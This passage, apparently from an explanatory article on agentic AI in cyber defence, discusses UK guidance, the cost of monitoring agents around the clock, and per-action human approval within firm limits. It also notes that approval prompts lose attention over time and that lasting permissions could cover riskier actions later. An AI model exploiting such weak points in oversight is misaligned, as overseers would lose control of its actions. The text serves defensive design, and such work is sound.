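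Most of this guidance is voluntary, though the UK may turn some of it into law. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reported in October that the government was likely to add AI protections to its Cyber Security and Resilience bill, with a focus on reporting incidents. Buyers can also put some pressure on suppliers. Heaton suggests asking a supplier which of the four network levels its agent uses, whose identity it acts under, what it logs and how to turn it off.

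### Objections about cost and lost usefulness

In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx supports the advice to monitor agents as closely as staff, but calls it "the part nobody budgets for". He points out that somebody must be able to stop an agent that works nights and weekends. Checkmarx sells security products, so it benefits if companies spend more, but the point is fair. The £13,000 for the UK trial, for example, covered only model use. Running agents only in office hours keeps the cost down at first, but a pipeline that runs thousands of jobs will eventually need automatic alarms and someone on call.

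Constant requests for human approval also slow developers down and, as Anthropic found, get less and less attention. NVIDIA's approach is to let the agent work freely within firm limits and require approval only for actions that would break one. Each such action needs its own approval, because a lasting permission could cover something worse later. A bug-hunting agent at level 3 should rarely trigger these requests, since engineers have already installed everything it needs.

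A broader objection is that attackers don't follow any of these rules, so careful defenders may fall behind. Dave Chismon of the NCSC concedes this in the agency's September article *One does not simply defend agentically*. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he called it an "inconvenient truth" that AI attacks will grow while automated defence may struggle to keep up. Defenders, unlike attackers, care whether they break a company's systems.

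Chismon proposes rating the risk of each defensive action and automating the safest first, often those that only advise a person. Finding vulnerabilities fits this approach well, because an agent can attack a test copy of the software before release and hand its results to developers. The strict limits therefore hinder bug-hunters less than other defenders. An agent repairing a live network needs access to it, whereas one looking for the caption bug needs only the code, a compiler and a browser that nobody else is using.
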